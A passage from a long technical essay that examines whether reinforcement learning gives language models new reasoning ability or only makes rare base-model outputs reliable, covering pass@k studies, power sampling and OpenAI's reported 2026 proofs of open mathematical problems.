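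Lucky guesses could explain some of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 school problems and for five of six AIME problems, after the researchers set aside an ambiguous case. The sample is small, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard.

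The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models' distribution. As further evidence, they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to give. This comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked reasoning, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k. The stronger model's text seems to have supplied methods that rewards for correct answers had not.

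Making an answer that appears once in 1,024 attempts reliable takes 10 bits of selection. If reinforcement learning provides only that much, a good enough prompt might provide it too, and the pointing reading would be right about these problems. But the unwritten proof needs 39.9 bits, and an experiment with 1,024 attempts cannot show whether training could provide that many.

### Problems that training gains and loses

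The 2026 papers mostly accept that base models often overtake trained ones at large k, but disagree about what this means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary training let the model solve, within 256 attempts, a noticeable fraction of the problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some of these problems came from a benchmark the model had not trained on. Over time, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

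So a model can make real gains even as its average falls. It may already have been able to solve some of the problems that seem newly solvable, perhaps once in 1,000 attempts, but solving them in fewer attempts is still useful.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports a plausible explanation for the losses from Zhou, which is that the small group of attempts the model makes at each problem during training often contains no correct one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts includes a success less than 8% of the time. Training then usually has no success to reward on that problem, while training on other problems keeps changing the model. A group of 32 would include a success about 28% of the time. When Yue and colleagues increased the group from eight to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better.

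If this is right, the losses come from how developers train models and are avoidable. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* likewise concludes that the losses reflect how training moves probability between problems. It cites evidence that rewards for partial progress can recover rare behaviours that a single reward at the end misses. Because ordinary training mainly strengthens common correct answers, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating that, preserving rare correct answers and discovering new ones as three separate tasks.

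Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually put the trained models ahead of their base models, and the main argument on the other side is that it would. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning on problems from many domains extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion when developers arrange the training problems in a suitable order.

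The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability being "already there". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Suppose a base model would solve a hard problem once in a million attempts. Training on easier problems raises this to once in 1,000, successes on the hard problem start to appear in training, and eventually the model solves it reliably. The base model would probably have failed all 1,024 attempts in a test, so the ability would have looked new, but training built it up from something the base model could do very occasionally.

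### Better reasoning by sampling alone

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed how they sampled from the models without changing the models' weights. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to one, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. They call the result a power distribution.

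Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single complete text with a probability of 40%, and another leads to four complete texts with a probability of 15% each. At a temperature of one quarter, the model picks the second opening about 84% of the time, because its four texts have a combined probability of 60%. The power distribution picks the first about 93% of the time, because it leads to the most probable complete text. This helps if a probable early step in a proof leads only to many improbable endings.

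Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, because that would require adding up a term for every possible text. Karan and Du approximated it by having the model revise its own text. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point in the text so far and writes a new version from there. The new version is more likely to replace the old one if the model gives it a higher probability, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each version. After ten attempted revisions, the model moves on to the next block. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with a single final answer per problem.

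| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics, the subject of the training, and beat it on programming. But lowering the temperature provided 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500, so much of the apparent benefit of training can come from no longer sampling improbable tokens. Power sampling's largest reported advantage over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, was this large partly because training had reduced the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

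Power sampling needs no grader, but it still selects outputs, using the model's own probabilities as the score. It also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues save computation by concentrating revisions on the few points where the model is most uncertain about the next token.

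Gains have been smaller on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of power sampling on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most probable token. On 90 earlier problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both solved 10.0%, and always choosing the most probable token solved 11.1%. With power sampling, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. The test covered only one small model, but it suggests that favoring the most probable text helps mainly when the model already tends toward the right answer.

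The method could easily make the unwritten proof less likely. If one flawed argument is 1,000 times as probable as the correct proof, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the flawed argument a trillion times as probable.

### How OpenAI obtained its proofs in 2026

Competition problems have known answers, and a base model may have seen many like them. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are a better test of whether excellent outputs are within a model's reach, although less information is available about the models that solved them.

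In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about covering a network with loops so that each connection belongs to exactly two of them. In August, an internal version of the company's next model, Astra, solved ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, and notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

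The September result took far more computation. OpenAI's agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an unreleased internal model, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports 10,000 agents. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, the agents found the proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. The agents' attempts at the other open Millennium problems and a few more used roughly another 170 billion tokens.

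On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234 in all, make up 6% of the problems tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

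OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is between one and 20 million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The most striking result shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. It did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours.

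If each problem had a single run, a full solution appeared in about 6% of runs. It would then be reasonable to try a few dozen more runs on a problem of average difficulty, far fewer than the 693 billion samples in the mathematician's case. But the average can be misleading, because the model may solve some of these problems in almost every run and others never. OpenAI also chose which results to publish after seeing them, which someone who cares about one particular conjecture cannot do.

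OpenAI has said much less about how it trained the model. The October announcement does not describe the training, and the company published prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prompts for the other 362 contained hints. An older report from The Decoder, *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, gives some indication of the method. It describes the model behind OpenAI's 2025 mathematical olympiad result as a general reasoning system, trained with reinforcement learning that the company also used for other products. The 2026 models probably had far more of this training, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much.

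### Telling a model that a problem can be solved

The prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture is the closest real counterpart to the mathematician's journal heading. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the prompt told the model not to dismiss the problem as unlikely to be solved because it was still open. It also told the model to work for at least eight hours before giving up and to divide the work among up to 64 agents. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland called most of the prompt "scaffolding" to get the model to make the necessary effort.

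Many mathematicians have described cases in which a model pointed out that people had failed to find a proof instead of looking for a new one. GPT-3.5 responded similarly when given only the title of a full solution to the alignment problem.

However, Howlett reports no run without these instructions, so the article doesn't show how much they helped. The instructions also told the model to run 64 agents for eight hours, and that much computation could explain the success even if the encouragement did nothing.

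An instruction that only stops a model from giving up has a limited effect, because it does not improve the model's attempts. If the model would otherwise try in one run out of ten, the instruction can make success at most ten times as likely, a gain of 3.3 bits. Much of GPT-4's improvement at predicting the Academy Awards came from giving up less often.

The Navier–Stokes case shows that news of a solution can influence which problems people pay to work on, but it isn't evidence that a model reasons better when told that a proof exists. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumours were related to work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Willison suggests that knowing of an unpublished solution might now be enough to trigger millions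 of dollars of spending on finding another.

A simple, direct test would be to give the same model the same set of open problems in every run, with the same amount of computation, and to tell it in half of the runs that each problem has been solved.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Pretraining supplied much of the mathematics. Howlett describes the cycle double cover proof as a combination of methods that people had already tried, with surprisingly few new ideas. The paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together. In both cases, the model could have learned most of the methods from the literature. It may also have had more recent knowledge. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on their problem for almost a year, using OpenAI's products among others.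 OpenAI considers it unlikely that data derived from this use helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

Reinforcement learning probably made the model much more likely to plan, check its work and persist over millions of tokens. The large first-attempt gains in the experiments on small models support this. We don't know how much of the ability behind the 2026 proofs the base models already had, because nobody has published their pass@k on the same problems.

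Long reasoning can make a rare proof common without any change to the prompt. In the earlier example, the proof has 77 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, so it gets them all right in a single pass about once in a trillion tries. If it can recognize a wrong step and retry it before moving on, it needs an average of 1.4 attempts per step, or about 110 for the whole proof, so a three-hour run can succeed. The total selection is still about 40 bits, spread over the steps at about half a bit each.

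This kind of selection does not help with a step that the model would almost never generate. More computation can help there, and the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem may have helped in that way. Their 2.7 million messages suggest that they also built on one another's partial results, so they should not be counted as 10,000 independent samples.

The remaining contribution of conditioning is hard to measure, and the published evidence gives no basis for a percentage. If OpenAI's standard procedure used much the same instructions for all 4,000 problems, nobody searched for a special prompt for each conjecture, which is evidence against reading the prompts as the result of a search. But the search may have happened earlier, during training, and the instructions may have added little to what the model would have done with the problem statement alone. In the earlier experiments with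 personas, labels and prompt searches, a well-chosen condition was mostly worth less than one bit, although most of those tasks left little room for a larger gain.

Dividing the credit for a success into percentages might not mean much, because the contributions of training and the instruction multiply. Suppose a trained model solves an open problem in 6% of the runs in which it tries, but tries in only one run in ten unless told to. The instruction raises its success rate from 0.6% to 6%, a noticeable difference. A base model that succeeds once in a trillion runs could also gain a factor of ten, but a million runs would almost certainly produce no proof with or without the instruction.
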